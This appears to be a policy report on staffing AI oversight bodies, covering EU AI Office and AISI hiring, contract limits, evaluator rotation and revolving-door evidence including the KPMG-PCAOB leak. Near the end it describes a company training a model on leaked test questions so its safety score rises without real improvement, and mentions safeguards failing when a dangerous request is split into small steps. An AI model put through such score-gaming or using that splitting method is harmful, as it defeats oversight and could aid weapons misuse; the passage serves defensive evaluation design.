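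If nobody left, adding 40 people to the existing 71 would bring the two units to 111, and more than a third of the staff would be new. If a quarter of the existing staff left during the year, the units would end it with about 93 people, 43% of them recruits. In either case, the experienced officials would have to train the recruits while handling the first cases under the new powers, much as the FDA's veteran investigators had to train newcomers between inspections.

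Outside experts think the Office needs many more people. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 staff working on the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Both figures are based on judgment rather than measured workload, but the Office would reach neither even if it filled every planned post.

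### Why hiring takes months

A specialist who wants one of the 2027 posts must register in a general database of candidates and separately send the AI Office an expression of interest. When a post opens, officials search the database for the best matches. The candidates they pick may have to sit computer-based multiple-choice tests before or after an interview, and the successful candidate must then pass a medical check. The process takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait.

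AISI puts candidates for technical posts through one or two skills tests and two to four interviews. It can choose tests that suit the post, whereas the Commission gives AI safety experts the same general test as other contract staff.

Candidates for the AI Office must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory command of a second. The citizenship rule excludes most American and British specialists and leaves a small group to recruit from. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that many of the best European experts have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

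Transformer also reports pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, which slows hiring further. The official rules are milder. When the European Commission (2026) advertised for a legal officer at the AI Office, it encouraged applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but said it reserved no posts for them and would choose on merit. Any pressure must therefore come from informal expectations, which are harder for an outsider to check.

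Pay at the Office is lower and less flexible than at AISI. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, and the top of AISI's ordinary range is about 60% higher than the top of that range. The real gap is smaller because EU salaries are taxed at low rates and staff can receive allowances for families and for moving from abroad. But the Commission sets a recruit's grade by a formula based on experience, so managers have little room to improve an offer to a strong candidate.

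Citizenship rules alone can't explain why the British hired faster; money and institutional freedom probably matter as well. AISI began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and its founders deliberately kept it free of much of the usual bureaucracy.

### The six-year limit

The Commission employs permanent officials, temporary agents and contract agents. It uses contract agents when it doesn't have enough officials for specialised work, and the planned AI Office posts are for contract agents. A contract agent's first contract lasts one year, and the first nine months are probation in the senior grade that covers technologists and lawyers. The Commission can renew the contract, but generally for no more than six years in total.

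Some contract agents in the EU's "offices, agencies, delegations or representations" can stay indefinitely. Despite its name, the AI Office doesn't qualify, because it is a directorate within an ordinary Commission department. Its job advertisements state the six-year limit. A specialist who reaches the limit might get an indefinite contract at an agency such as ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, which has been offered access to Anthropic's Mythos. The EU would then keep that person's knowledge, but the AI Office would have to ask another body for it.

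The limit does the most harm in teams whose staff most want to stay. The table shows a team that employs only contract agents, hires the same number each year, replaces leavers immediately and renews every contract for as long as it can.

| Staff who choose to leave each year | Turnover with no limit | Turnover with a six-year limit | Share of recruits who leave only because of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
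| None | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 74% |
| 10% | 10% | 21% | 53% |
| 25% | 25% | 30% | 18% |

If a quarter of the team leave by choice each year, few people stay long enough to reach the limit. If better management cut voluntary departures from 25% to 5% a year, total turnover would fall by 20 percentage points without the limit, but by only 11 points with it, from 30% to 19%. The limit therefore cancels much of the benefit of making the Office a better place to work. It would affect the team less if the team also included permanent officials.

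Specialists hired at the same time reach the limit on their contracts at about the same time. The AI Office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and *The AI Office is hiring*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, shows that the Commission was offering such specialists contract posts. Those who stay as long as they can will start leaving around 2030, and the 2027 recruits will follow around 2033. This makes it more likely that everyone who knows the reason for a decision will leave at about the same time.

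Six years may be long enough for technologists. Knowledge of particular models goes out of date much sooner, and many of these specialists would probably move on anyway. The limit is a bigger problem for the lawyers. A legal officer who joins in 2027 might help decide how much a company must disclose, then have to leave in 2033, just as another company's lawyers start citing that decision.

The planned posts also include operations specialists, who will track the Office's dealings with each AI company, follow up on correspondence and notice missed deadlines. Paralegals will maintain case files and manuals. These roles are a sensible response, because so much knowledge of a company's conduct is in individual inboxes. But if a file doesn't explain why officials accepted a company's excuse for a late answer, those officials may have reached their own six-year limit by the time anyone asks.

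### Two senior posts left empty

When the AI Office opened in mid-2024, it had no head of AI safety and no lead scientific adviser. Officials did not expect to announce either before that summer, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). The safety post stayed vacant for about 18 months. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the post had gone to someone with two decades of experience in digital policy, and that another recent departure would lead to further changes among the Office's leaders.

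The scientific post took even longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, but the Commission announced its choice only at the end of July 2026, days before enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems.

Both posts are now filled, and because nobody had held them before, the Office lost no predecessor's knowledge. But the delay did harm, because the safety unit spent its first 18 months hiring staff and developing its methods without a permanent head. Like American agencies with acting heads, it may have put off difficult commitments. Abate arrived too late to shape much of the preparation for enforcement.

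### Competing for the same people

Specialists have moved in both directions between the two bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from AISI to the AI Office's safety unit, and at least two people left the Office for AISI in 2025. These moves are too few to show which body attracts more of the other's staff, but the hiring rules favour AISI. It can offer a technical post to almost anyone at the AI Office, while the Office can recruit only AISI staff who are EU citizens, and it usually pays less.

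AISI therefore looks better able to replace the specialists it loses. It also has more to lose when they leave, because it relies on companies' trust and can't compel them to cooperate. The institute describes its access to companies' development methods as privileged, but the *New York Times* found that its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

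The AI Office keeps its legal powers even when staff leave. These include the power to access models and to order that risks be reduced, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office's weakness is that it replaces staff slowly, and from 2030 it will have to replace some who wanted to stay.

| | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000) below senior leaders, including an allowance for technical staff | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 advertisements, with low tax and possible family and expatriation allowances |
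| Contract length | A fixed period for specialists hired under class approvals | One year at first for contract agents, and generally six years at most |
| Eligibility | Almost any nationality for technical posts, though some need security clearance | EU citizens who know two official EU languages |
| Hiring time | No published average, but class approvals avoid open competition | Several months |
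| Legal powers | None to compel companies, which give access voluntarily | Can demand documents and access to models, order changes and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

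## Should evaluators be rotated between companies?

An office that keeps its evaluators still has to decide how long each should work on the same company. Someone who has tested three generations of a company's models knows its habits and can spot an evasive answer. The same person may also look only where problems turned up last time, or go easy on people they have come to like. Rotation guards against this, but the office loses some knowledge with every move, even though nobody has resigned.

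Experience can mean years in the job or familiarity with one site. An evaluator who moves to another company loses only the second, so it matters which kind of experience makes inspectors better or worse.

### Experience in the job

Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) found in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* that FDA inspectors differ a good deal in how they judge drug factories, partly because of their training and experience. Their earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, covers 14,162 inspections of 3,753 factories between 1990 and 2003, though the published figures may differ. In it, they examined what made an inspector more likely to report violations serious enough for the FDA to recommend a sanction.

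An inspector who had done ten inspections in the previous 12 months was 20 percentage points more likely to call for a sanction than one who had done five, and an inspector who had done 15 was 24 points more likely than one who had done five. Inspections done one to two years earlier generally had no significant effect. Recent practice still mattered after the three economists allowed for lasting differences between the most frequently inspected factories, in case the FDA was sending its busiest inspectors to the worst ones.

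More sanctions don't necessarily mean better inspections. In the draft, inspectors trained in sterilisation were about 26 points more likely to call for a sanction, while those trained in active ingredients were about 33 points less likely. Training may help inspectors find real faults in one area and dismiss false alarms in another.

If the result carries over to AI, assigning an evaluator to only one company could be a mistake even if familiarity with the company did no harm. If four companies each submit three models a year, an evaluator who works on only one company gets practice from three evaluations, while one who also helps colleagues with theirs could take part in several more.

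### Going back to the same site

The best test of both kinds of experience together comes from private auditors, who check working conditions in factories for the brands that buy from them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing firm between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory by different teams. The firm told them it assigned auditors based on language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team, so the worst factories probably did not get a particular kind of auditor.

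Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5, after accounting for problems that factories fixed between audits. But by the study's rounded coefficients, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the firm reported roughly 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. The increase levelled off at around nine years. Those four extra years raised reported violations by about five times as much as a return visit lowered them, so an office should worry much more about losing experienced evaluators than about leaving them with the same company.

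Short and colleagues suggest two reasons returning auditors report less. They may concentrate on the problems they found last time and miss new ones, or they may have grown friendly with the managers. The data can't separate these explanations, and the remedies differ. A second person with no history at the company could read the auditor's notes and catch a missed problem, but would be less help if a friendly auditor had left it out of the notes.

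A returning auditor might also report less because they are better at judging which violations matter. Testing that explanation requires data on later failures, not just a count of violations. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, linked FDA inspections of medical-device plants over seven years to later product recalls. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third, regardless of what the inspection had found. Inspection results also predicted future recalls less reliably as the investigator got to know the plant. If returning investigators had only stopped reporting trivial violations, their results should have predicted recalls at least as well as before.

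Those percentages are uncertain estimates of the effect, partly because Ball and colleagues had data on only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits. The FDA could also have sent the same investigator back to plants with unresolved problems, in which case part of the extra risk existed before the repeat visit.

A press release published by DOTmed, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), estimated that rotation would lead to about 100 fewer recalls a year, a drop of 20%. That estimate looks high, because two-thirds of the 4,767 inspections were already first visits. If the underlying risk were the same after every inspection, and all visits from the third onwards carried the 57% increase, turning every visit into a first visit would cut recalls by about 8%. The larger figure could still be right if repeat visits were concentrated at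 plants with unusually many recalls.

Rotation would also be difficult to apply to AI companies. The extra risk appears on the second visit, so a rule strict enough to prevent it would stop anyone from inspecting the same plant twice. The FDA has thousands of plants to send people to, but an AI evaluator under such a rule would run out of major companies after about four tests.

### When a new inspector changes the verdict

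Changing the inspector can also change the result, even when the factory has stayed the same. In the draft by Macher and colleagues, the strictest investigator was 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to call for a sanction, after adjustment for differences between factories. The FDA tries to rotate investigators so that none gets too close to a factory. Manufacturers and investigators told the researchers that, as a side effect, companies avoid improving their production methods, because a factory that has changed nothing can argue that the last investigator accepted its methods.

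An AI company might likewise keep a safeguard that one evaluator has approved even when a better safeguard is available. The office also can't tell, if a model's score falls after a new evaluator takes over, whether the model or the marking changed. The outgoing and incoming evaluators can check whether they mark differently by separately judging the same answers before the handover ends. Where they disagree, they have found tacit knowledge worth writing down.

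### Why veteran patent examiners say yes more often

Evidence on patent examiners seems to contradict the evidence on factory auditors. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) followed 9,960 applications filed at the US patent office in January 2001. Experienced examiners cited less prior art (earlier patents and publications that can show an invention isn't new), granted more patents, and more often granted them without first rejecting anything.

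The office gives examiners less time for the same work as they are promoted, so familiarity with applicants is not the obvious explanation. Promotions and bonuses depend on "counts", which examiners earn for a first decision or for closing a case but not for searching. For data-processing applications, a junior examiner had 45.1 hours to earn two counts, while one five pay grades higher had 31.6 hours, or 30% less. Examiners search less and grant more when a promotion cuts their time.

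Supervision also changes with experience. Senior colleagues review a junior examiner's work, but after roughly four to six years an examiner can earn the right to sign off applications alone. Veterans may need fewer searches because they know their field. They are also the examiners who stayed, and they may always have been more lenient. Few examiners in the sample had between five and seven years' service, which fits with concerns that many leave early. Lemley and Sampat considered whether veterans get stronger applications and concluded that this does not explain their results.

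Moving examiners between applicants would not change their quotas or fix the missing reviews. If an AI institute asks its senior evaluators to evaluate more models a year and releases their reports without review, it should expect them to become less thorough, whichever companies they are assigned to.

### Rotation and bribery

The oldest argument for rotation is that it prevents corruption. A company has more reason to do an official a favour if the same official will be there next year to return it. The economist Klaus Abbink tested this on students in Bonn for his working paper *Staff Rotation* (1999), which he later published as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

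In each of 30 rounds, a player acting as a firm could send up to nine "talers", the experiment's currency, to a player acting as an official. The official received three times the amount sent, then chose whether to favour the firm. Favouring it earned the firm 20 talers, cost the official 6 and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session. Each accepted bribe had a 0.3% chance of being discovered, in which case both players lost all their earnings.

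In some sessions pairs stayed together throughout, and in others the computer drew new pairs every round. With new pairs, the average bribe offered fell 44%, from 2.93 to 1.65 talers, and harmful decisions due to bribery fell by two-thirds. Most later experiments found that rotation changes the official's behaviour. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020), players who had accepted a bribe returned the favour less often when the bribe came from a stranger. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation didn't change how many firms offered bribes but reduced how many officials accepted them.

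Almost all the support for rotation as a cure for bribery comes from economic models and experiments like these, according to U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review for the customs sector. Abbink's experiment is a poor guide to AI because its players were anonymous. He drew the new pairs from groups of only three firms and three officials, so players often met again, but they couldn't recognise each other and he didn't tell them how small the groups were. Evaluators and AI companies would know each other, so a company that expects an evaluator back in a few years has a reason to stay on good terms.

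In AI testing, a mild exchange of favors is easier to imagine than outright bribery, which is probably not the main danger. An evaluator might soften a sentence in a report, and the company might deliver its next model promptly in return. The prospect of a job at the company could also lead an evaluator to soften a report, and rotation wouldn't remove that incentive because the next company is a potential employer too.

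### Time limits at nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each may stay at one plant. It has had trouble keeping these posts filled. A time limit creates a vacancy on a known date even when the inspector wants to stay, and the next person may have to move to take the job.

Bank supervisors also rotate the examiners who lead their teams at large banks. At Signature Bank, the examiner in charge's fixed term ended before the FDIC had found a qualified successor, so the bank did not get the new examiner that rotation is meant to provide.

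These cases don't rule out time limits, but a limit is only useful if the office has a replacement ready. If it takes six months to recruit a specialist and another six for them to learn the company, the office has to start recruiting a year before the limit expires. It also needs a way to extend a posting for a few months when recruitment fails. A minister can't easily use a published schedule to punish an unwelcome finding, which is an advantage over transfers that politicians impose.

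### Twelve evaluators and four companies

Suppose an AI testing office has 12 evaluators, three for each of four companies. The simplest rotation would swap whole teams every three years. At each swap, at least in the first cycle, every team would be new to its company, and the companies would know more about the earlier tests than the evaluators taking over.

Moving one person from each team every year avoids this. Each evaluator still spends about three years with a company, but every team keeps two members who were there before the latest change. The office can also spread the four moves across the year, each time moving the longest-serving member of the team.

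| Move | Staff on company A | Staff on company B | Staff on company C | Staff on company D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the moves | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| January, from A to B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| April, from B to C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| July, from C to D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| October, from D to A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At companies B, C and D, the newcomer works for three months beside the person who is about to leave. These overlaps leave company A's team one person short from January to October. The gap should move to a different company each year, preferably one that doesn't expect to release a major model.

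If an evaluator needs six months to get to know a company, as a new examiner at Signature Bank did, and does half the usual work in that time, the office loses three months' work with each move. If briefing the evaluator also takes a month of colleagues' time, the total is four months, or a third of a person-year. With 12 evaluators who each stay L years at a company, there are 12 ÷ L moves a year, and the office loses 4 ÷ L person-years of work a year.

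| Time with one company | Moves a year | Work lost each year | Share of the office's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 12 | 4 person-years | 33% |
| Two years | 6 | 2 person-years | 17% |
| Three years | 4 | 1.3 person-years | 11% |
| Five years | 2.4 | 0.8 person-years | 7% |

Abbink also points out that officials who rotate have to handle a wider range of work, so the employer needs better-qualified people and may have to pay them more.

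Rotating evaluators would not be worth losing 11% of the office's work if it only avoided a 4% drop in reported problems, as in the factory audits, but it could be if familiarity does as much harm as the medical-device study suggests. Neither figure applies directly to AI, where one missed capability may matter more than a dozen minor findings.

If a quarter of the 12 evaluators resign each year, three positions go to new people even without rotation, and a strict three-year limit raises that to about five. If people leave independently, a given company's team has a 16% chance of losing at least two of its three members to resignations in a year, and there is a 49% chance that this happens to at least one of the four teams. An office with that much turnover already gets plenty of fresh perspective from new staff, and should cancel a team's planned rotation in any year when one of its members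 has resigned.

Before each major report goes out, an evaluator assigned to another company could also provide a fresh view by spending two weeks reading the raw logs and looking for a different explanation for the results. With eight major reports a year, this would take 16 weeks, or about 0.3 person-years, less than a quarter of the staff time needed for three-year rotation. It would also give the reviewers more practice and leave a second person who knew each case. The companies would have to agree to let staff who work on a competitor see their confidential material, but rotation raises the same difficulty.

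It would be sensible for an office this small to have an outside reader on every important report and to rotate evaluators after about four years, with exceptions when a team is short-staffed. A limit below two years would move evaluators before they had seen enough of a company's models to compare them. Some specialists should not rotate. For example, the only chemist with the right security clearance has to work on all four companies' models, so they already see how the models differ.

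### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

An evaluator who works in a company's offices could learn things that no test of a finished model reveals, such as which warnings the engineers took seriously during training. But the evaluator would also grow familiar with the staff much faster than an inspector who visits a factory every year or two, because they would eat lunch with the people whose work they were judging and might see their government colleagues only on video calls.

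A time limit therefore makes most sense for resident evaluators. It would also help to have the resident gather information and a team outside the company decide what it shows. The outside team would keep its distance from the company and hold a record of what the resident knows in case that person leaves.

Placing two resident evaluators inside each of four companies would use eight of the office's 12 evaluators, leaving four to run the tests and judge the results. One resident per company would leave eight, but the office's knowledge of each company's daily conduct would then depend on a single official, who could resign at any time. A government that wanted residents would first need to hire more evaluators, and the 18-month delay is barely long enough to recruit and train them.

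The first eight residents would also need terms of different lengths. Otherwise they would all reach their limit at the same time, as the EU AI Office's contract agents may around 2030. If one resident at each company served two years and the other served four, each newcomer would join someone who already knew the company.

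## What happens when AI companies and their overseers hire each other's staff?

Rotating evaluators between companies doesn't stop those companies from offering them jobs. An evaluator who hopes for an offer may go easy on a likely employer or test its models harder to impress it. Someone who moves from a company into government brings knowledge of how the company works and perhaps some loyalty to it.

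### Why a job offer could make officials tougher

The effect of possible company jobs on officials' work should depend on why companies hire them. If a company wants technical skill, officials improve their prospects by mastering the subject and winning hard cases. If it wants influence over their former colleagues, they do better to make friends and avoid giving offence. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call these the "human capital" and "rent seeking" hypotheses.

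Officials can also serve their own interests by being tough on companies. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, describe a "regulatory schooling" view, in which officials favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them. An official overseeing AI could profit in the same way from a reporting requirement that only its drafters can understand.

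The prospect of a job at an AI company may give an AI evaluator opposite incentives. Finding a new way around a model's safeguards impresses any company, but reporting that a company gave an evasive answer doesn't help the evaluator get hired and may annoy a future manager.

### SEC lawyers and bank supervisors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes companies to court for false accounting, and many of its lawyers later join the law firms that defend such companies. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 of these civil cases between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had joined private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

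SEC lawyers who later joined firms specialising in SEC cases had been tougher enforcers while at the agency. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a median amount of SEC work, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile had obtained 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. There were also some signs of favours, with weaker enforcement on some measures when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or later joined firms that employed many former SEC staff.

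A lawyer who wanted to do a company a favour might never bring the case. The study could not check for this directly because the SEC doesn't release data on companies it investigated but did not charge. The study did look at cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found no difference in outcomes, but this is only indirect evidence that lawyers weren't dropping cases as favours.

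Lucca and colleagues studied the question by collecting about 34,000 CVs of current and former US banking regulators from a professional networking site. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer officials should leave for the private sector while their agency is being strict. Instead, more left at times and in places where agencies issued more of their most severe orders. This fits the schooling view, since banks under pressure need people who understand the orders. But the three economists concede that the test is crude, and counting moves can't show whether a particular examiner went easy on a particular bank.

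Their retention figures are more directly useful to an AI office. Of the people who started work at a banking regulator in 1988, about 88% stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner, and departures rose when the economy was doing well. An AI office may likewise lose people fastest when the industry is booming and there are the most new models to test.

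### Patent examiners and the firms that later hired them

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US patent office. Many junior examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later employed those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical group, so examiners can't simply pick strong applications from a firm they like.

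Patent examiners who left for a law firm had granted that firm 12.6% to 17.6% more patents, depending on the estimation method. They had also granted 6.2% to 11% more to other firms in the same postal district. An examiner can't know years ahead which firm will have a vacancy, so one who wants to work in a particular area has reason to please several firms there.

Tabakovic and Wollmann ran two tests of an innocent explanation, that patent examiners are more generous to future employers because they admire those firms' work and then choose to join them. This generosity was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, although admiration should not vary with the job market. Examiners who later left the patent office were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they tended to find jobs, while those who stayed were not.

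The extra patents seem to have been weaker. A patent granted to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of quality. An unspoken understanding or a habit of courtesy would produce the same figures without a secret deal.

### Why only some studies find favours

The studies compare different things, so their results can all be true. Suppose an official is generally 20% tougher than colleagues but 15% softer on a future employer than on other firms. In that employer's cases, the official is still 2% tougher than colleagues (1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02). A comparison between officials, like the one for SEC lawyers, would miss this favouritism, but the patent study would show it because it compared how the same examiner treated different firms.

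SEC lawyers and patent examiners also do different jobs. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC sees for itself how good the opposing lawyer is, and a tough one does the firm little harm because its clients pay the damages. A patent examiner's favour is a small decision that directly helps the firm filing the application. Supervisors are supposed to check junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their approval as mostly a "rubber stamp".

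An AI evaluator who publishes a striking flaw in a model is in a similar position to the SEC lawyer, while one who decides alone whether an ambiguous result deserves a warning is closer to the patent examiner. The American centre has stopped publishing, which has probably moved its evaluators towards the examiner's position, because other companies can no longer see who did rigorous work. An office with a dozen evaluators could not detect a 15% bias from its own statistics, so it has to rely on colleagues reading each other's reports to catch one.

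These differences support the argument in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that restrictions should vary with the agency an official leaves and the role they take. For example, an evaluator who joins a company's safety team poses a different risk from one who joins its lobbying team.

### What companies and governments gain

Hiring former regulators can make a company safer. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied American financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after the hire, measures of the firm's risk fell and its risk management activity increased, especially when the recruit came from an agency that directly monitors such risk.

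A firm may hire a former regulator because it has already decided to be more careful, so the recruit may not have caused all of the improvement. Shive and Forster also found that firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day they announced a hire. Investors might have expected better management or gentler treatment from the regulator, and the price rise alone doesn't show which.

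An AI company could gain in the same way from hiring a former evaluator who knows what makes a test convincing and which logs an outside tester will need. Shared technical language also prevents mistakes. In the earlier example of an evaluator who tested three generations of models, the company once supplied a version with the wrong safeguards. A former evaluator at the company would probably have asked which version the institute wanted.

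Governments gain the same benefit when they hire from industry, and the evidence on these recruits' loyalty is fairly reassuring. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that recruits favour their former employers at first, but that this fades over time. An AI office can therefore keep a recruit away from their old company's models for a year or two. If the office oversees four major companies, the recruit can still work on the other three.

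### How KPMG got its regulator's inspection lists

Such hiring can go badly wrong, as it did at the accounting firm KPMG. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of the audits that American firms carry out, and keeps its selection secret until it notifies the firm. Its 2013 inspections found faults in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG tried to improve its results partly by hiring Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it.

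The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) describes what happened, and KPMG admitted the facts in its settlement. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, Sweet copied confidential files, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year and the criteria for choosing them. On his first day at KPMG, his new colleagues asked him about the inspections over lunch. Sweet testified that a senior partner told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Within days he had given KPMG the list of banks whose audits were due for inspection.

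The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the files of all but two of the audits, so the firm could only coach its staff on inspectors' likely questions. But Sweet also passed the PCAOB's selection criteria to a consultant KPMG was paying to predict future inspections. He also pressed the firm to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader at the PCAOB. She sent him confidential information while KPMG was considering her, and joined the firm in August 2015.

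In March 2016 another inspections leader, Jeffrey Wada, learned that he had not been promoted. Later that month he called Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients that the PCAOB planned to inspect. This time KPMG could still edit the files, because auditing standards allowed 45 days after a report to finish assembling them. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the papers for seven banks and suggested changes. To hide the purpose of the work, a partner told staff it was part of a routine review of 35 banks.

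The results improved so much that one of the partners worried about explaining a later decline. Inspectors did not criticize how the audits had tested banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where KPMG had often done poorly. They judged two of the altered audits good enough to study as examples. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks and found faults in the same area in six.

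In early 2017 Wada supplied the next list, with 47 names. Sweet warned one partner, who then suspected that the firm had inside information. The partner's concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. According to Debevoise (2019), the staff who leaked the information had been seeking jobs at KPMG.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for illicit use of PCAOB data and widespread cheating by its staff on training exams. It also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). In 2022 the PCAOB fined the firm's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise those involved (PCAOB, 2022).

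Four people, including Sweet and Holder, pleaded guilty in the criminal cases, and Wada and a KPMG partner were convicted at trial. But in 2022 an appeals court ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the federal wire fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that the four guilty pleas no longer stand and that the government dropped its charges against the other two. Holder had already served eight months in prison.

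### If an evaluator took unpublished tests to an AI company

Suppose an evaluator joins an AI company knowing 200 unpublished questions that an institute uses to test whether models help with chemical weapons. The company could train its next model to refuse those questions. The model would then get a perfect score but might still answer similar questions that aren't in the test. As at KPMG, the inspection result would improve more than the work it was supposed to measure.

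A leak from an AI institute could help a company for longer than the PCAOB leak helped KPMG. The PCAOB chose new audits to inspect every year, so KPMG needed a new list each time, which is partly how the scheme came to light. Leaked test questions would stay useful until the institute replaced them. An evaluator who moved to an AI company could also pass on the institute's methods from memory, without copying any files.

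But some of what a former evaluator knows can make a model safer. Editing an old file did not improve the audit it described, whereas if an evaluator has learned that a model's safeguards fail when a user splits a dangerous request into small steps, the company can fix that weakness. Finding such weaknesses is one of the purposes of testing. The office needs to keep its specific questions secret but share many of its methods.

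AISI and the American centre can't punish a company for a poor result, so a company gains only reputation by gaming their tests. The EU AI Office can impose fines, so companies have a stronger reason to want its unpublished tests.

The PCAOB's ten extra inspections suggest a practical defence. An AI office can keep a reserve set of questions that no single evaluator has seen in full, and use it whenever someone who knows the main set joins a company. If the company's model does much worse on the reserve set, the office has reason to distrust its score on the main set.

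### Who has moved between AI companies and government

Most of the publicly known moves are from companies into government. Irving, Christiano and Burns had all worked at leading AI companies, and Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before joining the AI Security Institute, according to the institute. Transformer reports that Simon Möller left Google for the EU AI Office's safety unit. In the best-known move in the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly went from the American centre to Anthropic.

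Public bodies advertise impressive recruits but seldom announce where their leavers go, so scattered announcements of five moves in and one out are not a fair measure of staff movement. A systematic count would record the next employer of everyone who left, including those who went to universities and charities. Without one, five evaluators known to have joined AI companies could be all of an office's leavers or a tenth of them. The method used by Lucca and colleagues could produce such a count, since many technical staff post their job histories online.

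AI evaluators have a stronger financial reason to think about their next employer than the officials in these studies had. A patent examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, and a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000, so an examiner who becomes an attorney can at most about double their pay. AISI's technical staff can earn five or more times as much by moving to an AI company. Transformer reports that a few technical workers get packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But many of AISI's staff joined despite the pay gap, so the gap doesn't mean that every evaluator is trying to get a company job.

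### Current rules on jobs after government

American law mostly limits what former officials may do for a new employer, not whom they may work for. PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* describes a lifetime ban covering specific matters an official personally handled, and a one-year ban on senior officials contacting their former agency about anything. Officials still in office must also stay out of matters that affect a company they are negotiating a job with.

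The one-year ban applies only to officials whose basic pay reaches 86.5% of a senior federal pay level, or about $185,000 in 2022 prices, so at the American centre it probably covers the leaders but few of the evaluators. It restricts what former officials tell the government, not what they tell their new employer. Even a former director could therefore join an American AI company the next day and advise it on handling the centre, as long as someone else contacted the centre. For the same reason, a ban of this kind would not have stopped the KPMG leaks. Preventing such leaks requires confidentiality rules.

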